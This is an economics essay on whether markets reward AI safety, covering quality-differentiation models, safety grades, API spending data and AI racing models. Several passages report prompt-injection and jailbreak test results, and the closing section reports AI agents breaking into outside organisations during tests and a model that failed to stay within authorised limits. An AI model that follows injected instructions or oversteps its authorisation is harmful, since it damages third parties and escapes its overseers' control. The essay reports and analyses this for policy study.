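Even for private safety, the gap depends on how customers' tastes are spread. Benassi and colleagues also solved the model for tastes that cluster around the middle instead of spreading evenly. When the clustering is strongest, the rival's quality falls from 0.57 to about 0.50. In the dollar example, the better seller's profit rises to about $433,000 and the rival's falls to about $36,000. Between these two cases, a little more clustering can raise or lower the rival's quality, depending on how clustered tastes already were. We therefore can't use the model to predict how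 far a less safe developer would lag behind unless we know how demand for safety varies among customers.

### Why a third seller changes the outcome

There are more than two frontier developers, and in Shaked and Sutton's model, firms no longer offer different quality once a third enters. They assume that the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. Competition between the two best products then makes them so cheap that even the poorest customer would rather buy one of them than take a third, worse product for free. No firm wants to offer the third-best product, so if three firms enter, they all choose the highest possible quality. Because their products are identical, the price falls to zero and none of them makes a profit. Firms can foresee this, so only two enter if entry costs anything.

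A wider range of incomes leaves room for more firms, but not many more. In Shaked and Sutton's proof, the income at which customers move up to the next product must more than double at each step. By the same argument, there is room for at most three firms if the richest customer has less than eight times the income of the poorest, and at most ten even if the richest has a thousand times as much.

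In AI, a third developer might enter anyway because it has a rich parent company or hopes to replace one of the leaders. The model then predicts that all three would offer the best private safety they could, and that customers would get it at cost. The close competition in capability that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024 roughly resembled this. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's revenue was nearly seven times what Tom's Hardware estimates it spent on serving customers. Those customers may be paying for a difference in quality. A shortage of computing power could also keep prices up, since a developer that can't serve any more customers gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. These figures don't show whether safety is part of what customers are paying for.

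In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) extended the argument to products that cost something to supply. They asked whether all customers would rank the products in the same order if each were sold at the cost of serving one more customer. If so, and if no customer were close to indifferent, only a limited number of firms could survive with different products and prices above cost. That limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes, so a larger market doesn't raise it. They called this a natural oligopoly and expected it where firms improve quality mainly through research or other fixed spending.

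Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* develops the role of sunk costs, the fixed spending a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. When technology determines the sunk cost of entry, a bigger market supports more firms. In one simple model, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost, so with an entry cost of $1 billion, a $100 billion market supports 10 firms and a $400 billion market supports 20. But firms choose how much to spend on research, and a bigger market gives them more to gain from outspending their rivals. If this raises each firm's sunk spending from $1 billion to $4 billion, the $400 billion market still supports only 10 firms. Economists call such research spending an endogenous sunk cost because it results from competition.

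Frontier AI is a good candidate for a natural oligopoly because training and research require fixed spending, and safety research adds to it. Safeguards that add to the cost of every request have a different effect, because buyers may disagree about whether they are worth the extra cost. Suppose a million tokens cost $4 to supply and screening them for attacks adds 50 cents. If both versions sold at cost, a bank that valued the screening at $2 would choose the screened version, and a hobbyist who valued it at 10 cents would choose the other. Many sellers could therefore survive by offering different amounts of screening. A market with room for only a few frontier developers might still have room for many companies that run those developers' models, or open-weight ones, with different levels of protection.

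### Strict and permissive models

Customers can also disagree about which product is better even when both cost the same. The school and the novelist, for example, want different things from a chatbot. A developer that makes its model stricter therefore attracts some customers and repels others, rather than improving the product for everyone.

Suppose two developers sell to 100 schools, which prefer strict models, and 100 novelists, who prefer permissive ones. Each customer would pay $30 a month for the kind of model it prefers and $12 for the other kind, and serving a customer costs $4 a month. If both developers offer strict models, they compete the price down to $4 and make no profit. If one offers a permissive model instead, it can charge novelists $30 while the other charges schools $30, and each makes a profit of $2,600 a month. Neither gains by going after the other's customers, because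 it would have to charge everyone less than $12 and would make at most $1,600. The two developers earn the same profit, unlike the sellers of better and worse quality, one of which earned seven times as much as the other.

This arrangement needs enough customers of each kind. With fewer than 45 novelists, the permissive developer would do better to cut its price and sell to schools too. The strict developer would have to respond, and both would earn less.

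Real customers judge refusals, capability and other kinds of safety together. Mussa and Rosen expected most of their results to hold for products with several qualities, as long as the customers who care most about one also care most about the others. A bank may well want both the most capable model and the best protection for its files. A security researcher may also want the most capable model, but with as few refusals as possible. If many customers are like the researcher, customers will not all rank the models in the same order.

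### What rivals can copy

These arrangements last only while sellers keep their products different. If a safety feature brings a developer an extra $10 million a month and a rival copies it after three months, the developer earns only $30 million from it, and may not develop it if the research costs more than that. In the standard model with two sellers, the rival prefers not to catch up, but a third developer has no such reason to hold back.

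The safer developer can also copy the less safe one, often more easily than the reverse. Developing a safeguard may take years of research, but a developer can usually switch one off in an afternoon. Shaked and Sutton assumed that each firm sells a single product. When Dall'Ara and Sartori instead let each seller offer its best version and any degraded copy of it, the lower-quality seller makes no profit. In the earlier example, the firm with a quality of 1 can also sell a version with a quality of 4/7, so the two firms compete the price of that version down to zero. Only the firm with the best version earns sales revenue, and only from versions that its rivals can't match.

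When several firms compete in this way, each risks spending money on a product that turns out to be second best, so they invest less, and the best product on the market is worse than the one a monopolist would have developed. But fewer customers get degraded versions, and some get a decent product for free. A monopoly may serve society better if the cost of improving the best version rises steeply with quality, while two competitors do better if that cost is mostly fixed.

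Refusals are even easier to copy when a developer can offer strictness as a setting, because it can then serve both schools and novelists with the same model. OpenAI might have done this with the "adult mode" it reportedly shelved. If both developers in the example offered both settings, their products would be identical again and the price would fall to $4.

A developer can prevent this by credibly promising not to sell certain versions. If the strict developer promises schools that it will never offer a permissive model, its rival can charge novelists $30 without worrying that the strict developer will compete for them. The promise raises both developers' profits, and probably does no harm when the disagreement is about erotica. It is more dangerous when the permissive model helps with weapons, because a terrorist needs only one developer that will sell to him. The strict developer then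 pays for its safeguards, but the terrorist buys from its rival and the public is hardly any safer.

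## Do frontier models differ in safety, and do customers pay for the difference?

Anthropic sells Claude to companies partly on its safety. xAI took the opposite approach when it launched its Grok chatbot in 2023, promising that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Both companies evidently think models differ in safety and that some customers care about this, though not all of them want more of it. Tests confirm that models differ, but it is much harder to tell what customers will pay for safety, because the developers with the best safety ratings also tend to make the most capable models.

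### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades over six areas.

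Most of the indicators describe what a company does, such as letting outsiders test a model before release or protecting employees who report dangers. Only four are benchmark scores that measure how its models behave. All four are in the area called Current Harms, which also covers watermarks, privacy, military work and the company's response to incidents.

| Developer | Overall grade | Current Harms |
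|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Developers with better safety procedures don't always have better-behaved products. Meta ranked fourth overall but scored lower on Current Harms than Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that have published no safety framework.

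A bank choosing a model would learn little from the overall grade. Companies earn credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, neither of which protects the bank's files. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's published weights, which let users remove the safeguards, may account for part of its low grade, but the institute also told it to improve its weak benchmark results.

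### Tests of models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When its staff used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. The American government regards DeepSeek as a rival, and developers in both countries have since released newer models. But the choice of questions is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and a customer could detect it with a few dozen requests of its own.

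The gaps between leading American models are smaller. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test of hidden instructions by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt worked about 5% of the time on Opus 4.5, and about 12 or 13% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When attackers could try 100 times, they succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5 and roughly 90% against the other two. The safer model therefore reduces risk proportionally more for a bookkeeping company that receives an occasional hostile invoice than for one targeted by a determined thief. Developers choose which results to include in their launch material, so those results are likely to be flattering.

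Which model looks safest also depends on the test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that some attempts to bypass safeguards worked better on Claude than on its own o3 and o4-mini. In one test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A law firm might prefer a model that declines to answer over one that gives a wrong answer, but the maker of a quiz app probably wouldn't.

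### Models that refuse less

Nous Research, an American open-weight developer, used a low refusal rate as a selling point. It launched Hermes 4 in August 2025 alongside its own test, RefusalBench, on which models score higher the less they refuse, except on a few subjects such as harm to children. Hermes 4 scored 57%, Grok 4 about 51% and GPT-4o about 18%. Someone worried about misuse could use much the same data to rank the models in the opposite order.

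Traffic on OpenRouter, the API marketplace, offers some evidence on demand for permissive models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play made up roughly 15% of OpenRouter's recent traffic, compared with nearly 50% for programming. Role-play users mostly chose models far below the frontier. They may have wanted fewer refusals or just lower prices. xAI's models had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic for part of 2025, so Grok's reputation for permissiveness didn't keep programmers away.

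### What customers choose when they pay

Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter for 2025, and checked many of their findings against records, up to June, of companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure. They compared each model's price with its score on a capability index that combines several benchmarks. At the same score, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens never reached 30%.

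Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an equally capable open-weight one costs $1. A customer who picks the closed model must think the differences that the capability index leaves out are worth at least $9 in total. Those could include speed, reliability, reputation, unease about Chinese developers, or safety. The customer might even place a negative value on safety, for example if it valued the closed model's extra reliability at $12 but would pay $3 to avoid its refusals.

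The same researchers also estimated how strongly customers respond to price. Their preferred method uses day-to-day differences in what hosts charge for the same model, and it implies that a host cutting its price by 10% sells a little over 10% more tokens. Because the method compares hosts of the same model, it can't show what customers would pay for a safer one. The researchers recorded speed and data retention policies, among other things, but not safety scores.

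Adding the Future of Life Institute's grades to their data wouldn't solve the problem. Every Claude model would get Anthropic's C+, but would also share Anthropic's brand, sales staff and strength in coding, so a statistical model couldn't separate the effect of the grade from the effects of those other traits. Separating them would require safety scores that differ between models from the same developer.

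More recent data come from AI Gateway, an API marketplace run by the cloud hosting company Vercel. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the marketplace's tokens but received 14% of the spending, while Anthropic received 64%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. By those figures, a token from an open-weight model cost, on average, about an eighth as much as one from a closed model.

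A month earlier, Anthropic had 65% of the spending on 30% of the tokens, and its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, as Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reported. Customers can switch models on AI Gateway by changing one line of code, so it is unlikely that they paid Anthropic's prices only because they were stuck. (Vercel values every token at the developer's list price, so customers with discounts paid less than these figures imply.)

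These customers are clearly paying for quality of some kind, but that quality could be capability alone. Suppose a coding task uses a million tokens, which cost $10 from a good model and $2 from a cheap one. The good model fails 5% of the time and the cheap one 15%, and each failure wastes $100 of a programmer's time. On average, a task then costs $15 with the good model and $17 with the cheap one, so even a company that gave no weight to safety would pay five times as much per token for the good model.

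Coding is the largest use of Vercel's AI Gateway, and Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending there in July. In June, it received at least 72% of the spending in every use that Vercel classed as high-stakes, compared with 61% overall, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026). Customers might have chosen Claude for high-stakes work because it was safer or because it was more accurate, and private safety overlaps with accuracy. If a coding assistant deletes a company's database, the company loses the data whether we call that a safety failure or a lack of skill.

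### When customers chose the lower-rated developer

In April 2026, Google's models handled nearly 40% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, and DeepSeek's handled less than 1%. By July, Google's share had fallen to 11% and DeepSeek's had risen to about a quarter. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer-facing products such as personal assistants. The Future of Life Institute had given Google's AI division a C for safety and DeepSeek an F. But DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the marketplace's average price, and for the teams building these products, the savings outweighed any safety concerns. The teams may have faced little of the risk themselves, since a personal assistant that leaks data or misleads people mostly harms its users.

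In September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched new top models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two days apart. Over the first 12 days, TechCentral.ie reported, Astra took 7.7% of spending on AI Gateway and Fable 5.1 took 3.7%, and twice as many teams used Astra. The models cost the same per token, so price doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic has the better safety grade, so any preference for its safety was too weak to outweigh whatever else customers liked about Astra.

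Anthropic's lead on AI Gateway has since shrunk. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* puts Anthropic's share at about 32% in Vercel's November report, half what it was in December 2025. A change in how Vercel counts spending could explain part of this sudden drop. Customers may also have moved to cheaper Claude models, since Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's low-priced line, ranks second among the most widely used paid models in TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). If the fall is real, safety was probably not the main reason for Anthropic's large share in August, because its lead in safety is very unlikely to have halved in two months.

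### Whose choices the spending reflects

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks what American businesses spend through the payments company Ramp, and finds that 1% of them supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Venture-backed companies make up much of that 1%. In October the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median business in the top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee. Hospitals and small banks could therefore care a great deal about safety without having much effect on this revenue.

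Customers who valued a developer's safety might also be slow to leave it, but the evidence on loyalty is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took most of their traffic from older versions. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, which drew few users away from Gemini. On Azure, more than half of companies used only one model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one. Vercel's November report, by contrast, found that three in four teams moved on from a model within a month of its peak. Clubic reports that six in ten of the teams that moved went to a different developer.

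The difference may come from the customers. People who use AI Gateway have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and a team of two counts the same as a team of 2,000 in Vercel's figure. Even strong loyalty would be poor evidence about safety, since a company might stay with Claude because it has spent months adapting its software to the model.

### What customers say they want

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed chief information officers at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. It found that 78% used OpenAI's models in products or daily operations and 44% used Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic ahead for 2025. The two firms may have counted different kinds of spending, but each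 got a result that suits its own investment. Knowing which model a company bought also doesn't tell us whether safety was a reason.

Buyers can say in a survey that safety is essential without giving anything up. A choice experiment makes them weigh it against price and capability by showing them pairs of hypothetical models and asking which they would buy. Suppose buyers split equally between a $10 model that leaks a file once in 10,000 uses and an otherwise identical $8 model that leaks one twice as often. The typical buyer then values the extra protection at $2. Few if any experiments of this kind have been published on frontier models, and they would still record only what buyers say they would choose, since no money changes hands.

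People's stated preferences can be a bad guide to what they do. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) offered MIT students a free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more willing to hand over real addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. This reduced their friends' privacy rather than their own. External safety has the same problem, because a buyer may sincerely want other people to be safe and still choose a cheaper, less safe model.

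### Anthropic's sales pitch and its warning

Dario Amodei argues that companies want models they can control and understand, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to invest in safety. Anthropic's success with business customers fits that argument, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Claude is good at coding. Anthropic has a reason to prefer Amodei's explanation in public, because it lets the company tell customers, regulators and staff that safety and profit go together.

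In its stock-market filing, Anthropic also warned investors that the differences between competing models may narrow. That could either help or hurt safety. A bank that now picks the most capable model regardless of its faults could choose the safest one if several were equally capable. But if rivals also matched Claude's private safety, Anthropic would have little left to charge extra for, and customers would choose by price.

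### A cleaner test

A marketplace could measure what customers will pay for safety alone by offering them two versions of one model with the same capability and speed, one of which resists hidden instructions better. It would show customers both versions' scores from an independent tester and randomly vary the premium each customer pays for the safer version. If 70% chose the safer version at equal prices and 50% chose it at a 10% premium, half the customers would value the protection at 10% of the price or more. A developer could run the test while introducing a new safeguard, to avoid selling anyone a deliberately weakened model.

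External safety needs its own test, comparing two versions of a model that answer harmless questions equally well and differ only in how reliably they refuse to help with weapons. If the theory is right, customers would pay almost nothing extra for the safer version. Another version could also store prompts, which some customers would presumably pay to avoid. The safeguards should be tested separately because a customer may like one and dislike another, and a combined test could hide the dislike.

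The test would also need nearly 10,000 customers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52% choosing the safer version. AI Gateway has enough customers, with 200,000 teams, but if its spending is as uneven as Ramp's, most of the money comes from about 2,000 of them. With 1,000 of those in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. It would also have to be quick, because a model on AI Gateway now loses half its use in about six weeks.

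## Does more competition between developers make models safer or less safe?

A developer gives up more by spending another month on safety testing when a rival may launch in the meantime. Many economists therefore expect competition to make frontier models less safe. Others have found conditions under which extra rivals reduce the danger or rivals restrain one another. They disagree about how much a developer gains by being first, who suffers if something goes wrong, and whether one developer's caution helps if the others proceed anyway. These factors often matter more than the number of developers.

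### A toy contest

As an illustration, suppose several firms race for a prize of $1 billion, and each divides its effort between speed and safety. If a firm puts a share *x* of its effort into speed, its chance of winning is proportional to *x*. If it wins, it has an accident with probability *x*, in which case it earns nothing.

A lone firm can't lose, so it puts almost all its effort into safety. Suppose instead that two firms each put 10% of their effort into speed. Each wins half the time, and a winner avoids an accident 90% of the time, so each firm expects to earn $450 million. If one firm raises its share to 20%, it wins two times in three and expects $533 million. Its rival then speeds up too, and they continue until each puts a third of its effort into speed. Neither then gains by changing its share, and each expects $333 million.

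With *n* firms, a firm that accepts an accident risk of *x*ᵢ while the others accept *x* earns an expected share *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)/(*x*ᵢ + (*n* − 1)*x*) of the prize. In equilibrium, every firm chooses *x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). The accident risk is therefore 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it stays below 50% however many firms compete. Going from one firm to two raises the risk three times as much as going from two to five.

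Speed may matter less if customers can easily switch to a product that arrives later. If a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of *x*, the risk falls to 25% with three firms and 29% with five. The risk with five firms is then lower than the risk with two in the original contest.

### Why more rivals might add to the danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. For a company that cares only about profit and earns nothing if it loses, *e*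 is 1.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When *e* and μ both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

Extra teams don't always increase the risk. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. When μ is 5, so that capability counts for much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. In this version only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

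*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Firms in the race divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

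When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that the firm that builds AGI gains $10 billion if there is no catastrophe, but a catastrophe costs every firm $50 billion. If one firm races alone, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the firm expects to lose $2 billion. But if its rival is already racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose $10 billion. Joining might raise the risk to 25%, but it would also give the firm an even chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to $8.75 billion. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

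Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then pay for safety alongside capability. These firms probably choose to do so because they still expect to gain from AGI and would lose that gain in a catastrophe. A firm that is racing only because others are has less reason to spend extra money on safety.

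Even in this model, adding a government project that put safety ahead of speed could improve safety. It would offer a safer route to AGI and could make private firms more cautious.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the number of developers might affect the risk of catastrophe. Gan starts with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions, so the differences between cases are more informative than the exact percentages. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. But if arriving early mattered half as much for winning the prize, the risk with three companies would be 49%, lower than with two companies under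 the original assumptions.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In this model, each player chooses how much to restrain its technology. A less restrained technology is more likely to win, but the least restrained one determines the risk of a catastrophe, which would hurt every player equally.

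A player who is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally careful, at a level set by the player who most wants to win. One stable outcome is always for every player to be completely reckless, because no player can reduce the danger alone, so Polborn compares the safest stable outcomes.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning, and a player with a 10% stronger technology beats a single rival 95% of the time. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win, but the player's own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes. If the 10% advantage beats a single rival only 57% of the time, the risk is below 7% with two, three or five players.

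This reassuring result assumes that the newcomers are no keener to win than the original players. If one of the five values winning twice as much as the others, the risk is 48%, higher than with the original two. Real developers differ widely in their attitudes to safety, and each new one increases the chance that at least one will be reckless. Separate accidents could also add up. If five companies each release a model that criminals can misuse, the public faces five sources of danger, whereas Polborn's players face only the worst one.

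### Can rivals slow down together?

A developer that publicly commits to caution might persuade its rivals to slow down, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can leave every firm better off. The toy contest shows the same effect. If one of the two firms irrevocably limits its speed to 28% of its effort, the other does best to choose 32%, and the accident risk falls from 33% to 30%. The committed firm's expected earnings rise from $333 million to $337 million, but most of the gain goes to its rival, whose expected earnings rise to $363 million. If the committed firm limited itself to 10%, its expected earnings would be only $271 million, less than if it had made no commitment.

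Gan is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the calibrated race, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace. If the prize is small compared with what a company keeps whether it wins or loses, a slight slowdown by one company can make the others speed up. A rule that applied to all three would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

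*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe isn't enough to slow a race without any rule, because a catastrophe would hit every company no matter which one caused it. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out when a company decides whether to deploy before its rival, and does not deter any company from deploying first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how fear of disaster can restrain developers when a pause by the leader reduces the danger. The paper considers two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they develop their models at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop their models. A disaster is possible only while the more capable model is ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

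Suppose developing at full speed makes a firm's profit grow by 12% a year and its rival's shrink by 6%. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever a model is ahead of it. If that rate is below 3% a year, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above 6%, racing forever is no longer a firm's best response to a rival that does the same, and both firms can sustain a pace that safety knowledge can match. Between 3% and 6%, either racing or the slower pace can last. Both firms prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. If the effects on profit were five times as large, the thresholds would be 15% and 30%, so racing could persist at much higher disaster rates.

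To sustain a slower pace, the firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. If a new model becomes visible only on release, a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival can react. If that delay is long enough, the firms cannot sustain the slower pace at intermediate levels of danger.

Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that teams are safest when they know least. With two teams, *e* at 1 and μ at 2, the disaster risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if everyone knows everything. Their result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their teams choose a safety level only once. Teams that know more can tell when a contest is close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile, but they can't respond if a rival does the same. Frontier developers release several models a year and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and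 Koh's version seems closer to their situation.

### How competition could help

Competition can protect users by letting them compare models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who deals with several developers' models, each with aims somewhat different from the user's. The user can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model if the user's aims are close to some weighted average of the developers' aims.

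Suppose an accountant gives equal weight to accuracy and to saving money. One model weights them 80/20 and another 20/80, so the average matches the accountant's preference. If the second model weighted them 70/30, no average of the two would match. Adding ten more models that favoured accuracy wouldn't help.

Developers may well share this kind of bias, because they train their models in similar ways. The result also concerns how well models serve the user's aims, so it is an argument about private safety. If the user is a fraudster, several models that together serve him perfectly are worse for everyone else than one model that refuses to help him.

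Rivalry can also make developers wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes two firms that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it privately first. If their technologies are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own model is safe. When private tests are unreliable, each may hold back and let the other take the risk, even though they would earn more in total if both released now. If the first to release keeps a larger share of the market, however, both may release too early. The paper also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and so prevent further harm. A company can withdraw a chatbot it runs itself, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

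Safety requirements can make it easier to enter the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which an established company must meet a limit on safety loss and a newcomer need not. In one case the paper solves, a model built purely for performance has a safety loss of *L*, the limit is τ, and the established company takes a performance loss of (√*L* − √τ)² to meet it. If *L* is 100, the performance loss is 25 under a limit of 25 and 64 under a stricter limit of 4. The newcomer can avoid this loss and compete on performance. This makes the market more competitive, but only because the newcomer is allowed to be less safe, which is harmless only if its model can do little damage.

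The most optimistic argument is that developers copy one another's good practices. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order of events fits the argument, although all three companies were also under government pressure at the time.

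Copying a safety technique doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because developers can use the extra safety to go faster. Suppose every firm in the toy contest adopts a technique that halves the chance of an accident at any given speed. With two firms, each then raises the share of effort it puts into speed from one third to two thirds, and the accident risk stays at 33%. The same happens with three firms or five. Gan finds a weaker version of this effect. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Copying a slower release schedule would avoid this problem, but that is the practice a company trying to win has least reason to copy.

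### How much is it worth to be first?

The models make different assumptions about the reward for speed and about who suffers in a disaster.

| Model | What speed gains | Who suffers in a disaster | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy contest | A better chance of the whole prize | Only the winner, which loses the prize | More risk |
| Armstrong and colleagues | First place, which matters more the greater the enmity | Every team | Usually more risk |
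| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A better chance of reaching AGI first | Every firm, even one that stays out | More risk |
| Polborn | A better chance of winning, or a larger share | Every player | Less risk, if newcomers are no keener to win |
| Gan | Better odds of a prize that a later arrival can still win | Every company | More risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits while the lead lasts | Both firms | Two firms only |
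| Choi and colleagues | A larger market share than the second firm gets | Society, and the firm as far as it is liable | Two firms only |

An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that AI development is not a race, because there is no finish line, rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and AI products have few network effects, meaning they gain little usefulness as more people join. A developer that moves fast may therefore help its competitors catch up. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that was best for them as a group, because none could get ahead. In reality, companies publish late and keep much of their research private.

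Choi and colleagues give reasons to think early leads can last. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. An assistant that has learned someone's habits is harder to replace. A developer with the best internal model can also use it to build the next one faster, and this advantage doesn't depend on keeping customers.

On customers, the rapid turnover in the sales data supports the sceptics. Suppose the best model on the market earns its developer an extra $100 million a week. If customers can move freely, launching four weeks late costs $400 million. If instead the first company to launch kept those customers for five years, launching a day after it could cost $26 billion.

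Customer-switching data can't show how much a developer gains by using its best model for its own research. If that advantage grows with each model generation, companies could have good reason to race even if customers switch every few weeks.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its 2023 policy, which had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had given itself a comparable exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The two companies' policies converged on a weaker commitment, the opposite of a race to the top.

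In Polborn's model, a careful company that stops achieves nothing if a more reckless one sets the level of danger, which is one defence of Anthropic's change. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's slower equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only the leader waits. But firms in that equilibrium also pause when they are level, as long as they aren't too far ahead of safety knowledge. Under Anthropic's rule, a company pauses only with a significant lead, so if three developers are close together and all follow it, none of them pauses.

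Developers did pause later in the year, after their own systems had caused harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another incident. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

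OpenAI did not release that model, so speed was not all that mattered. A developer whose software attacks other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it suffers more from such accidents than the most pessimistic models of competition assume. But it has much less reason to pause over a danger that has not yet caused an incident. The summer pause was also short enough for OpenAI to launch GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

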